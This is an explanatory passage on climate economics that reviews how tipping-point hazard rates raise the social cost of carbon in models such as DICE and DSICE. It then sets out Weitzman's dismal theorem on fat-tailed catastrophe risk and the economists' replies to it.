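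In the last column of the table, halving the hazard rate at every level of carbon also halves the marginal hazard, yet the price rises from $71.20 to $73.10. With the straight-line hazard, it rises from $54.80 to $77.20. In the formula, scaling the whole hazard curve changes m and h together. In the simplified setting above, with a permanent loss and a 2% discount rate, raising both increases the price until the hazard rate reaches about 2% a year, and lowers it after that. Beyond that point, the catastrophe is so likely to come soon that preventing it this year has little benefit. Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's hazard rates are above 2%. Most estimates for the real climate are well below 2%, where a higher hazard curve does mean a higher price.

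### Tipping points in models built on DICE

Most modellers who work with hazard rates apply them to tipping points. *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012) adds an unknown temperature threshold to a simplified version of DICE. Crossing it changes the climate system itself, for example by making temperature more sensitive to carbon dioxide. The model's planner chooses the best policy each year and, whenever warming reaches a new high without crossing the threshold, learns that temperatures up to that level are safe.

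Lemoine and Traeger divide the effect on the price much as van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw do. Their "marginal hazard effect" is the product of how much a tonne warms the planet, how much that warming raises the chance of crossing the threshold, and how much crossing it would reduce well-being. Their "differential welfare impact" is the extra harm a tonne does if the threshold has been crossed. Together, the two effects raise the best near-term carbon price by about 40% in their main cases, and by 45% at most. The resulting policy lowers peak warming by up to half a degree. The price rose only slightly more when they assumed a planner who particularly dislikes risks whose probabilities are uncertain.

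A tipping point in their model takes effect at once, whereas an ice sheet would take centuries to melt. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, let the damage build up gradually. They used DSICE, a version of DICE in which chance events occur over time and the planner responds to them. They derived the hazard rate, 0.25% a year for each degree of warming since 2000, from a survey of climate scientists. Once tipping begins, output falls step by step over 50 years until the loss reaches 10%. The chance that tipping has begun is about 2.5% by 2050, 13.5% by 2100 and 48% by 2200.

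The risk of even this slow and fairly unlikely event raises the 2005 price by about half, from $10 to $15 a tonne of carbon dioxide. (Lontzek and colleagues quote prices per tonne of carbon, which are 3.67 times as high.) The extra $5 only delays the tipping point, moving its expected date from 2214 to 2234. Lontzek and colleagues repeated the calculation for 32 combinations of hazard rate, final loss and speed. Doubling the final loss roughly doubled the extra price, and a slower process lowered it. For a severe event that unfolds quickly, the carbon price more than tripled.

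*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2017) used DSICE with a hazard rate of 0.35% a year per degree and a smaller average loss of 5%, again over about 50 years. The loss is equally likely to be about 2%, 5% or 8%, and its size is unknown until tipping begins. Including the tipping point raises the 2005 price from $26 to $51 a tonne of carbon dioxide, even though under the best policy there is only a 25% chance that tipping begins by 2150.

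The increase is larger than in the earlier study, despite the smaller loss, partly because Cai and colleagues used Epstein–Zin preferences with a high aversion to risk. Risk aversion raises the carbon price more when the average loss is larger. For a process that takes about five years, with an average loss of 10%, increasing risk aversion from 2 to 10 raises the price from $75 to $95. With an average loss of 2.5%, the same change raises it only from $35 to $36.

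The price also responds strongly because the tipping point lowers the rate at which damage is discounted. Without any climate policy, the tipping point would add almost nothing to expected damage before 2050 and at most 40%, in the late 2100s, yet it raises today's price by 60%. Ordinary damage in DICE is a share of output, so it is largest when people are rich, and the planner discounts it at 3.7% a year. A permanent loss from tipping depends little on economic fluctuations, and including it lowers the rate that fits the damage as a whole to 2.4%. The climate beta in DICE-2023 rests on a similar argument.

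Cai and colleagues also let economic growth vary at random, as it does in real economies. These are their prices for 2005, converted to dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide:

| Risks in the model | Price |
|---|---|
| None, with consumption-smoothing as in DICE-2007 | 10 |
| None, with the weaker smoothing used in the rows below | 26 |
| Uncertain growth only | 17 |
| Tipping point only | 51 |
| Both | 34 |

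Consumption-smoothing is a preference for keeping consumption even over time. In deterministic models η sets its strength, and a lower η gives a lower discount rate when the economy is growing. Cai concludes that each risk raises the price above that of ordinary DICE, and that the two together do not raise it further. But the effect of adding a risk depends on which risks the model already includes. Adding a tipping point to uncertain growth doubles the price, from $17 to $34, while adding uncertain growth to a tipping point cuts it by a third, from $51 to $34. Uncertain growth also cuts the price when there is no tipping point, from $26 to $17. One explanation is that a planner who dislikes risk treats uncertain growth much like slower growth. Climate damage is a share of output, so it also grows more slowly, and with weak smoothing the discount rate does not fall enough to make up for this.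 Adding up the price increases from studies of single risks can therefore give a figure that is much too high.

### Estimates for particular tipping points

The loss in DSICE stands in for an unspecified tipping point. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) aimed for estimates based more on physics. Only 21 of the 52 studies they found on the economics of tipping points represented the physical process at all. They rebuilt the equations for eight tipping points in one model, with separate damage estimates for each country, and made 10,000 Monte Carlo runs.

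The average price rose by 24.5%, from $52 to $65 a tonne, and the median increase was 18.8%. Most of the rise comes from methane escaping from frozen deposits under the sea (13.1%) and carbon from thawing permafrost (8.4%). Loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet adds 2.9%, loss of the Greenland ice sheet 1.8% and a more erratic Indian monsoon 1.3%. Dieback of the Amazon rainforest adds only 0.1%, but that figure covers little beyond the carbon released, which equals about five years of current emissions, and leaves out the loss of species.

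Including a slowdown of the Atlantic currents that carry heat northwards lowers the price by 1.4%, because it would spare some countries part of the warming. Sea ice and snow reflect sunlight, and their melting adds less to further warming as their area shrinks. Allowing for this lowers the price by 1.7%.

Dietz and colleagues also varied emissions, discounting, the behaviour of the tipping points and the way damage affects growth together in one large set of runs. The price then rose by 42.8% on average, and it at least doubled in about 10% of runs. The average depends heavily on how much the worst runs count. When they raised η from 1.5 to 2 and changed nothing else, the average increase rose from 24.5% to 58.2%, while the median reached only 22%.

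Barrage and Nordhaus took the 1% tipping-point loss in DICE-2023 from Dietz and colleagues, who found that the eight tipping points together reduce consumption by about 1% at 3 °C of warming. Yet tipping points raise the price by nearly half in DICE-2023, about twice the average increase that Dietz and colleagues found. One likely reason is that losses rise faster with warming in DICE, so each extra tonne adds more damage. At 6 °C, the loss is 4% in DICE but only 1.4% in the original study.

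Dietz and colleagues think their 24.5% estimate is probably too low. They left out tipping points that nobody had yet put into an economic model, such as the loss of the northern forests, and 12 of the 56 possible links between the eight they included. Their methane estimate is also uncertain, with an increase of anywhere from 4% to 49% depending on how much gas the deposits release. Links between tipping points might matter a great deal. Cai reports a 2016 study with DSICE in which five interacting tipping points raise the price almost eightfold. In Dietz and colleagues' model, however, the harmful and beneficial links roughly cancel out.

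### A rule of thumb

Hambel, van den Bremer and Van Der Ploeg, in *A new way to price carbon*, offer a formula that needs no computer model. They start with ordinary damage, which they put at 0.9% of world output for each degree of warming. With world output at $115 trillion and warming of about 0.49 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, each tonne does about 51 cents of damage a year. The damage grows with the economy, so they divide the 51 cents by the discount rate (4%) minus the growth rate (2%) and get $25.50 a tonne.

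They then add climate disasters such as floods and storms. Each degree of warming raises the annual chance of a disaster by 9.6 percentage points. A disaster destroys 1.5% of the world's capital on average, which they raise to 1.63% to allow for risk aversion, and they value that capital at $2,875 trillion. Multiplying these together as before gives another $110, and a small adjustment to the interest rate takes the total to $139. The disaster rate would be 0.3% a year even without warming, but this baseline is not part of the multiplication.

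Finally they add a tipping point after which each tonne causes 39% more warming. The yearly chance of reaching it rises by 0.6 percentage points per degree of warming. The formula has one term proportional to this marginal risk and another proportional to the level of risk that warming has created, because a tonne will do more harm if the climate has tipped. Together these terms bring the price to $182. In *Three Reasons to Price Carbon Under Uncertainty*, van den Bremer, Hambel and van der Ploeg derive the rule formally and find that it comes close to the full numerical solution.

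Even if the rule is accurate in that sense, its inputs may be wrong. At 1.25 °C of warming, they imply a disaster rate of about 12% a year, or one disaster every eight years. Each would destroy $43 trillion of capital, more than a third of a year's world output, and no weather disaster on record has cost nearly as much. If the true losses are smaller, the disaster part of the price shrinks in proportion. The rule is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for the $182 price it gives.

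The studies' prices are for different years and use different discount rates, so their increases are easier to compare. The table's second column gives the number of percentage points that each degree of warming adds to the yearly hazard rate.

| Study | Added hazard per °C | What happens | Increase in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw, straight-line hazard | about 1.4 | Productivity falls 20% at once | 256% |
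| Lontzek and colleagues | 0.25 | Output falls 10% over 50 years | 50% |
| Cai and colleagues, tipping point only | 0.35 | Output falls 5% on average over about 50 years | 100% |
| Hambel and colleagues, tipping point only | 0.6 | Each tonne causes 39% more warming | 31% |
| Dietz and colleagues, main runs | varies | Eight separate tipping points | 24.5% |

The largest increase comes from the model with by far the highest marginal hazard and the most severe and sudden loss. Judging by the other models, a moderate tipping point adds 25% to 100% to the price. That is a substantial increase, but smaller than the effect of lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1%, which raised the price in DICE-2023 more than fivefold.

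### When more risk leaves the price unchanged or lowers it

Catastrophic risks that do not depend on emissions can lower the present value of the damage from a tonne. Suppose a tonne does $1 of damage a year for ever. At a discount rate of 2%, that damage is worth $50 today. If there is also a 1% chance each year that an asteroid or a war wipes out humanity, the damage is worth only about $33, because there may be nobody left to suffer it. The extinction risk has the same effect as adding one percentage point to the discount rate. Stern's review set ρ, the pure rate of time preference, at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance that humanity does not survive.

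The risk of an unrelated catastrophe can raise the price if the catastrophe would leave people alive but poor. Suppose it halves everyone's consumption and climate damage stays the same share of consumption. The tonne then does 50 cents of damage a year instead of a dollar. With η = 2, a dollar counts four times as much to people with half the consumption, so the damage counts as $2. The tonne's total damage is worth $67 today, compared with $50 if there were no risk of catastrophe. Only a risk of extinction or near-extinction clearly lowers the price.

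A catastrophe that has become unavoidable is no reason for a higher carbon price, at least if nothing can soften it. In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, the price drops from $71 to $11 once productivity has collapsed. In DSICE, it drops as soon as tipping begins, although most of the damage is still to come. Olijslagers, van der Ploeg and van Wijnbergen find the same downward jump in *On Current and Future Carbon Prices in a Risky World* for tipping points that damage the economy directly. The price need not fall after a tipping point that makes the climate more sensitive, because each later tonne then does more harm. In Hambel and colleagues' projections, it jumps instead. The price can also jump if passing one tipping point makes others more likely.

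The price can fall even before the event if people expect it to happen anyway. Wiskich (2024), in *Social Costs of Methane and Carbon Dioxide in a Tipping Climate*, calls this the "inevitability" effect. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an ice sheet will already be collapsing by the time a tonne's warming takes effect. The tonne can then cause the collapse only in the other 40% of cases, so the risk it adds counts for 40% of its full value. A government that expects a hotter future therefore calculates a lower price, which makes that future more likely. Wiskich finds this effect only when a single tipping event is possible. If several tipping events can follow one another, and each degree of warming adds the same amount to the yearly risk, the tipping part of the price is the same share of world income whatever the temperature path.

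A hazard can also level off. Suppose the yearly risk of losing a forest is zero below 2 °C of warming, rises to 5% at 4 °C and stays there with further warming. Each tonne emitted at 3 °C adds to the risk. At 5 °C the risk is at its highest, but another tonne doesn't increase it, so the risk to the forest doesn't justify charging for that tonne.

Thresholds create a similar pattern. In Lemoine and Traeger's model, a threshold can be crossed only when the temperature reaches a new high, so the risk disappears when warming stops. Wiskich shows that the timing of the peak then matters a great deal. A little extra warming decades before the peak brings forward a crossing that would have happened later anyway, while the same warming at the peak can cause one that would never have happened, so a tonne that raises the peak is much more costly. After the peak, a tonne that does not push the temperature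 to a new high adds no tipping risk.

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013), in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, object to this treatment. They assume that a tipping point can still occur after temperatures stop rising, or even while temperatures are falling. If this is right, each tonne adds to the risk for as long as it keeps the planet warmer, both before and after temperatures peak.

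The evidence does little to settle which shape is right. Lontzek and colleagues used a survey of scientists about five tipping points under three broad ranges of warming up to 2200, and turned the answers into a hazard rate that rises in proportion to warming. Three ranges are too few to show whether the hazard rises that way. If most of the increase in hazard comes between 2 and 3 °C, their method gives too low a price for the tonnes that take the world through that range and too high a price for later tonnes.

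## Why expected damages can grow without limit: Weitzman's dismal theorem

Van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw could price a catastrophe because they assumed it would cut productivity by 20%. Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, asked what happens to the price if nobody knows how bad the worst outcome might be. In 2009 he published the dismal theorem, which shows that under certain assumptions the expected value of averting catastrophe is infinite. He later wrote a simpler version with only two possible futures.

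### A price with two possible futures

Weitzman's simple version has two periods, the present and the distant future. With probability 1 − p, people in the future consume a normal amount, C. With probability p, a catastrophe leaves them with c, a small fraction of C. Avoiding a tonne of emissions today raises future consumption by the same tiny percentage in both cases. The social cost of carbon is then proportional to

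(1 − p) × C^(1−η) + p × c^(1−η)

The value of an extra dollar is C^(−η), but the exponent here is 1 − η because the tonne's damage is a percentage of consumption, which comes to fewer dollars when consumption is low. If η is 2 and the catastrophe cuts consumption to a tenth of normal, each dollar counts a hundred times as much, but avoiding the tonne saves only a tenth as many dollars. Avoiding it is therefore worth ten times as much in the catastrophe as in the normal future.

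If C is 1, the price without a catastrophe is also 1. Weitzman measures how bad a catastrophe is by x = −ln c, which rises by 2.3 each time c falls to a tenth of its value. He then makes the catastrophe both worse and rarer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that consumption falls to a tenth of normal, and that the probability of worse catastrophes falls slowly, in proportion to 1/x². The table compares this with a faster fall, in proportion to c². In both cases η is 2.

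| Consumption in the catastrophe | Probability, falling slowly | Relative price | Probability, falling quickly | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.09 | 1% | 1.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 1.25 | 0.01% | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 0.11% | 2.1 | 0.0001% | 1.001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0625% | 7.2 | 0.000001% | 1.0001 |

Each step down the table makes an avoided tonne ten times as valuable in the catastrophe. When the probability falls slowly, the first step cuts it to a quarter, the next to four ninths of that, and the next to nine sixteenths of that, so the price keeps rising. It would be 41 at c = 0.00001 and 279 one step later. When the probability falls quickly, each step cuts it to a hundredth, so the catastrophe adds less to the price at each step and the price returns to 1.

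A realistic distribution would give some probability to each of these catastrophes. With the four slowly falling probabilities in the table, the relative price would be 8.7. The worst catastrophe would account for 6.25 of that, although its probability is only one in 1,600.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls this strong tail dominance and illustrates it with building codes. Suppose planners who allow for the worst earthquake in a hundred years decide to keep buildings 100 metres from a fault. They then repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in a thousand years, in ten thousand years and so on. Usually the distance soon stops changing much. Under strong tail dominance it keeps growing, to 200 metres, 400 metres, then 1,000 metres, so there is no best distance. Nordhaus calls it weak tail dominance when rare events change the answer a lot but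 it still settles.

How quickly the price rises depends heavily on η. With the slowly falling probabilities and DICE's η of 1.5, the price is only 1.06 in the last row, and consumption would have to fall to a hundred-millionth of normal before the price reached 2.6. If η is 3, the price is 26 in the second row. If η is exactly 1, the catastrophe has no effect on the price, because the number of dollars saved falls exactly as fast as the value of each dollar rises. In the limit the price is infinite for any η above 1, but at 1.5 that limit has little bearing on catastrophes people could survive.

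Even with an η of 2, most of the increase comes from outcomes that nobody would survive. For someone who would normally consume $20,000 a year, the four rows correspond to consumption of $2,000, $200, $20 and $2 a year. The price has risen by only a quarter at $200. The much larger increases in the last two rows depend on the value the formula assigns to human extinction.

### What counts as a fat tail

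Whether the price settles depends on how fast the tail thins, and economists use "fat" for tails that thin at different rates. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if its probability approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. An exponential tail loses a fixed proportion of its probability with each unit of severity. By this definition the normal distribution, or bell curve, has a thin tail. The Pareto distribution, whose probabilities fall as a power of the outcome, has a fat tail, and so does the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve.

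Weitzman calls a tail fat when a certain average, the moment-generating function, is infinite. In *Understanding the Improbable*, Conte and Kelly (2021) use "fat" only for tails that follow a power law, and call the lognormal tail "heavy". Nordhaus cites a classification in which even the normal distribution is medium-tailed, and only distributions with a fixed limit are thin-tailed. He adds that Weitzman's definition comes close to assuming the theorem. The quantity that becomes infinite in the theorem is the same kind of average as in the definition, so the substantive part of the theorem is Weitzman's argument that catastrophes will have such a tail.

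A fat-tailed distribution can still have a finite average. Conte and Kelly explain that when the probability of exceeding a value x falls as 1/x^k, the mean is finite if k is greater than 1, and the variance is finite if k is greater than 2. They cite two studies that put k at 2 for climate sensitivity. If that is right, climate sensitivity has a finite average but infinite variance.

Whether a tail counts as fat also depends on the quantity being measured. The quickly falling probabilities in the table fall as a power of consumption, so their tail is fat in terms of consumption, yet the price settles. The same probabilities fall exponentially in x, the logarithm that Weitzman uses, so their tail is thin in terms of x. Nordhaus makes the point with a model in which the probability density near zero consumption is proportional to c^k. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite as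 long as k + 1 is greater than η. In that model, the value becomes infinite only with a very fat tail, a very high η, or some of each.

The damage function links a fat tail for temperature to a fat tail for the logarithm of consumption. Most models at the time divided output by 1 + aT², where T is warming and a is a small constant. Weitzman preferred to multiply output by e^(−aT²). Fitted to a 3% loss at 3 °C, both formulas give a loss of about 8% at 5 °C. At 10 °C the loss is 26% with the first formula and 29% with Weitzman's, and at 20 °C the losses are 58% and 74%.

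Suppose that warming twice as high is eight times less likely. Under the usual formula, doubling an already very high level of warming cuts consumption to about a quarter of what it was. With η = 2, an avoided tonne is then worth four times as much in an outcome eight times less likely, so the price stays finite. Under Weitzman's formula, if some level of warming cuts consumption to a tenth of what it would be without warming, twice that level cuts it to a ten-thousandth. An avoided tonne is then worth a thousand times as much in an outcome still only eight times less likely, so the price has no limit. Past warming has been too mild to show which formula is right. Weitzman acknowledges that he can't prove his is better, but says nobody can disprove it either.

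### The theorem of 2009

The two-outcome formula takes the probabilities as given. In the 2009 article, Weitzman argues that anyone who learns about a risk from limited data should believe that its probability distribution has a fat tail.

His model again has two periods, this time about two centuries apart. Y is the logarithm of future consumption divided by present consumption, after subtracting all climate damage. If Y is 0, people are as well off as today, and if it is −2.3, they have a tenth as much. Weitzman asks how much consumption people today would give up to provide one extra unit, with certainty, to people in the future. The answer is the expected discount factor:

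E[M] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

Here β is the weight that society gives to future well-being. The expected discount factor is high if there is a serious chance that future people will be poor.

Suppose first that Y follows a normal distribution with a known average, μ, and a known standard deviation, s, which measures its spread. Then

E[M] = β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

This is finite, and economists have used it in many studies. The term with s² is the effect of uncertainty. With η = 2, it multiplies the discount factor by about 7 if s is 1, 3,000 if s is 2, and 66 million if s is 3.

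Nobody knows s, so people have to infer it. Weitzman models this with Bayesian updating. People start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of s, and revise it as evidence comes in. His prior is proportional to 1/s^k, where k represents how much people know before they see any data. He chose this form because the conclusion should not depend on the units of measurement.

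Each new observation makes a large spread less likely, but only by a factor of about 1/s, so after n observations the probability of a large s falls in proportion to 1/s^(n+k). The discount factor grows with s like e^(η²s²/2), which eventually outpaces any power of s. With η = 2 and n + k = 100, the product of the two shrinks until s reaches 5 and then grows without limit. The discount factor averaged over all possible values of s is therefore infinite. More data would move the turning point to a larger s, but no finite amount would remove it.

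The same argument explains why the tail becomes fat. Averaging many bell curves with different spreads gives a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has tails that fall only as a power of the distance from the middle. With a known spread, the chance that Y falls short of its average by more than five times that spread is about one in 3.5 million. If people have to estimate the spread from ten observations, the chance is about one in 3,700. Data mostly show what happens in the middle of a distribution, and Weitzman argues that they contain too few extreme events to make the tail thin.

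The result hardly depends on the shape of the original distribution. Weitzman's proof covers distributions with a hard limit on how bad outcomes can get, as long as the limit depends on the unknown s. The result also depends little on the form of the utility function, as long as relative risk aversion stays above zero when consumption becomes very small. This condition is weaker than the η above 1 that the carbon price formula requires, because Weitzman is valuing a guaranteed unit of consumption, whereas an avoided tonne saves less in absolute terms when people are poor.

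John Geweke found the core of the result earlier, in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001), where CRRA stands for constant relative risk aversion. He showed that expected utility is finite for every value of η if consumption follows a lognormal distribution with a known average and spread, but can become infinitely negative if people have to learn the average and spread from data. Geweke called the existence of expected utility "fragile", meaning that a small change in what people know can destroy it. Weitzman credits the note as pioneering. He extended the result to other distributions and utility functions and applied it to climate change.

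The infinity comes from extreme outcomes. When s is 5 and η is 2, the values of Y that contribute most to the average lie about 50 below μ, where consumption is roughly 2 × 10⁻²² of its usual level, too little to keep anyone alive.

### A cap on the loss

Weitzman keeps the discount factor finite by setting a floor, D, below which consumption cannot fall. He thinks of D as the level at which people die, and gives death a utility of zero. To choose D, he uses the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. If someone would pay $500 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, that value is $5 million.

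For a single person, Weitzman puts this value at about 100 times annual consumption. His parameter λ (lambda) is a similar number for the whole of civilisation, or even for life on Earth. He expects it to be much larger than 100 but does not know how large. With η = 2, the lowest possible consumption is

D = 1 / (1 + λ)

The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and about 0.1% if λ is 1,000. In the two-outcome example, a floor of 1% would limit the relative price to 1.25, a floor of 0.1% to 2.1, and a floor of 0.01% to 7.2.

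Weitzman gives an example of how much λ matters. Suppose a catastrophe that ends all life has a probability of 0.5%, λ is 1,000 and η is 2. Without discounting, people would give up 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. His equations imply that, for a probability q and η = 2, this share is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

With the same probability q, the share is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if it is 10,000. The share depends only on the product of q and λ, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect.

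The formal theorem is that the expected discount factor grows without limit as λ does. Conte and Kelly list four conditions for it:

- Relative risk aversion is positive.
- Growth equals an average plus a spread multiplied by a standard random variable.
- The prior for the spread falls as a power.
- There is a finite number of observations.

For any fixed λ, enough data would bring the discount factor to its true value, because people would learn that outcomes near the floor are too unlikely to matter. But however much data there is, a large enough λ makes the discount factor as large as one likes. Weitzman thinks that for climate change, data are scarce and nobody knows λ. He expects λ to matter more than the choice of discount rate or η, which economists know at least roughly.

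Weitzman considers other ways of removing the infinity as unsatisfactory as a cut-off. An analyst can limit marginal utility or choose a prior that thins faster than any power of s, but the result then also depends on an almost arbitrary limit. Analysts can show that they have left out nothing important only if the tail is thin.

Weitzman wanted Monte Carlo runs to cover losses up to at least 99% of consumption before modellers discarded the rest. No model did this at the time.

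### How likely is extreme warming?

Weitzman estimated some probabilities of extreme warming to show that the danger was not purely theoretical, although his theorem does not depend on any particular probability. Giving equal weight to 22 studies of climate sensitivity that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had cited in 2007, he found an average probability of 5% that climate sensitivity is above 7 °C. From the tails of the studies' probability distributions, he judged the chance that it is above 10 °C to be about 1%.

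Climate sensitivity in this narrow sense leaves out the greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, for example from thawing permafrost. To add them, Weitzman used a standard formula:

warming from a doubling = 1.2 °C / (1 − g)

Here 1.2 °C is the warming without feedbacks, and g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. A g of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C and 0.9 gives 12 °C. Margaret Torn and John Harte estimated from Antarctic ice cores that the released gases add 0.067 to g. This would raise the 5% point from 7 to 11.5 °C and the 1% point from 10 to 22.6 °C.

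Weitzman rounded these down and assumed that, if governments tightened climate policy only gradually, there was a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He thought such temperatures would effectively destroy the planet as people know it. He called the figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

The formula also shows how physics could produce a fat tail. The closer g is to 1, the more warming a small increase in g adds. Conte and Kelly explain that thin-tailed uncertainty about feedbacks can therefore produce a fat-tailed distribution for climate sensitivity. Most of the uncertainty about extreme warming comes from a small range of g.

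Scientists have since narrowed the range. According to the IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, the best estimate of climate sensitivity is still 3 °C. The likely range is 2.5 to 4 °C, compared with 1.5 to 4.5 °C in the previous report, and the very likely range is 2 to 5 °C. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, the chance of more than 5 °C is at most about 5%.

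The IPCC's figure is comparable to Weitzman's 5% chance of more than 7 °C, because both leave out the gases that warming releases. Adding 0.067 to g in the same way would raise 5 °C to about 7 °C, not the 11.5 °C he got. His 2009 probabilities now look too high, at least for the amount of carbon dioxide he assumed.

A lower 5% point does not show how quickly the probabilities fall beyond it. In lecture slides titled *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman fitted a normal and a Pareto distribution to the same two facts, a median of 3 °C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5 °C. These are the chances that each gives to higher values:

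| Climate sensitivity above | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | 6% | 2% |
| 10 °C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12 °C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

The two distributions agree up to 4.5 °C by design, but differ by a factor of three at 6 °C and 20,000 at 10 °C. Conte and Kelly knew of no study that had tested whether the estimated distributions fall as a power law or exponentially. Researchers usually publish only an average and one or two points near the edge of the range, which either kind of distribution can match.

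The past offers little help in estimating the tail. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman points to air bubbles in Antarctic ice, which record 800,000 years of carbon dioxide levels. The concentration stayed between 180 and 300 parts per million until the industrial era and had reached 385 when he wrote. Before the industrial era it had never risen by more than 30 parts per million within a thousand years, but the latest rise of that size had taken 17 years. Weitzman thinks the unknown tail matters much less for asteroids than for climate change, because astronomers know something about the orbits of asteroids and how often they have hit the Earth.

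### Weitzman's reading of his own result

Weitzman did not think that society should spend everything it has on preventing climate change. In the 2009 article he warns economists against abandoning cost-benefit analysis because of the theorem, and against treating λ as just another parameter to plug in. He argues that economists who publish a price that leaves out the extreme tail should have to explain why the tail doesn't matter. He also wants more research on extreme outcomes and less on refining estimates of the most likely ones. That research should include ways of cooling the planet quickly in an emergency, though not as a replacement for cutting emissions.

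Weitzman was blunter in the later two-outcome paper, where he calls the infinite price "an absurd result!" and says something must be very wrong with the model behind it. The possible faults he lists include the fat tail itself, the behaviour of the utility function near zero consumption, and the assumption that the worst outcomes come no later than milder ones. Other economists have challenged the same premises. Weitzman thinks there are more than enough plausible ways to explain away the infinity, but he doesn't think this makes the tail unimportant. Avoiding a tonne of emissions can still have a large, finite value if it makes the worst futures less bad.

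Weitzman therefore describes the theorem as a "cautionary tale". He writes that how much the tail should raise the carbon price is an empirical question, but the answer depends on probabilities that people know hardly anything about, a problem he calls the "dismal dilemma". He could not give a convincing estimate of the effect because any result depended on the details of the model that produced it.

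## Objections to an infinite carbon price, and the replies

Weitzman took the infinite carbon price as a sign that something was wrong with the model, and other economists tried to find the fault. Nordhaus responded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* in January 2009, just before Weitzman's article appeared in print. Weitzman (2009) replied two months later in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. Both published revised versions in 2011, Nordhaus in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* and Weitzman in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*.

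Critics questioned five assumptions: that well-being falls without limit as consumption nears zero, that extreme outcomes are likely enough to matter, that an infinite expected loss justifies an infinite price, that climate change is the only threat of its kind, and that people cannot change course in time. Weitzman readily gave up the infinity, calling it "a side show". He said the real problem was that the resulting finite price depends on how the analyst removes the infinity.

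### What a dollar is worth to people with almost nothing

With the usual utility function and an η above 1, utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that, under this assumption, people should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a strike were one in a number with a million zeros. Since no society would do that, he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death. Pindyck similarly argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, its expected value is finite however fat the tail.

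Weitzman replied that Nordhaus uses the same utility function in DICE. If the function is wrong for very poor people, he argued, then DICE's results depend on an arbitrary choice of function. He also showed how hard it is to say where the limit should be. For the United States, he put the value of a statistical life at about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. To apply this to the climate, he treated 10 °C of warming as equivalent to the death of humanity. He then calculated the probability of that warming if greenhouse gases settle at various concentrations, measured in parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. He used the fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves for climate sensitivity from his lecture slides, which agree up to 4.5 °C.

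| Concentration | Above 5 °C, fat tail | Above 5 °C, thin tail | Above 10 °C, fat tail | Above 10 °C, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ppm | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.83% | 0.00000001% |
| 600 ppm | 15% | 14% | 1.9% | 0.001% |
| 700 ppm | 25% | 29% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 800 ppm | 38% | 42% | 4.8% | 0.64% |

With a fat-tailed distribution, the chance of 10 °C of warming at 800 ppm is about 5%, and 5% of 200 years of income is ten years of income per person. With a thin-tailed distribution, the result is about 15 months. Weitzman warned that the ten-year figure had "many serious flaws". It should be lower because the warming would take centuries, but perhaps it should be much higher because the death of humanity is worse than one person's death.

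The table also supports a surprising point in Pindyck's article, that a thin tail can justify more spending than a fat one if the value of a dollar has a limit. At 700 or 800 ppm, warming above 5 °C is slightly more likely with the thin tail. If damage were already near its maximum at 5 °C, the thin tail would give the higher carbon price.

Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, put a bounded utility function into a climate model. They argue that Weitzman combined a utility function and a probability distribution that don't belong together. They prove that, under the usual assumptions about risk aversion, the expected value of a guaranteed dollar is finite for every possible distribution only if the value of a dollar levels off as consumption falls to zero. They prefer a function they call Pareto utility, in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional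 to 1 / (C + a)^(k+1), where C is consumption. They set k to 1.5 and a to a quarter of normal consumption, which makes relative risk aversion 2 at normal consumption. The table gives the value of an extra dollar as a multiple of its normal value.

| Consumption as a share of normal | Usual function, η = 2 | Pareto utility |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 4 | 3.6 |
| One tenth | 100 | 24 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 51 |
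| Zero | no limit | 56 |

Ikefuji and colleagues used this function in a simplified DICE that covers two decades, with random shocks to output. The best cut in emissions for the first decade was 9.2% without uncertainty, 9.1% with moderate shocks and 8.6% with large ones, because people in the model saved more as a buffer and spent less on cutting emissions. Fattening the tail hardly changed the best cut. In one comparison, it made a collapse that left 80% of the world in extreme poverty about 34 times as likely, but the best cut stayed at 8.9%.

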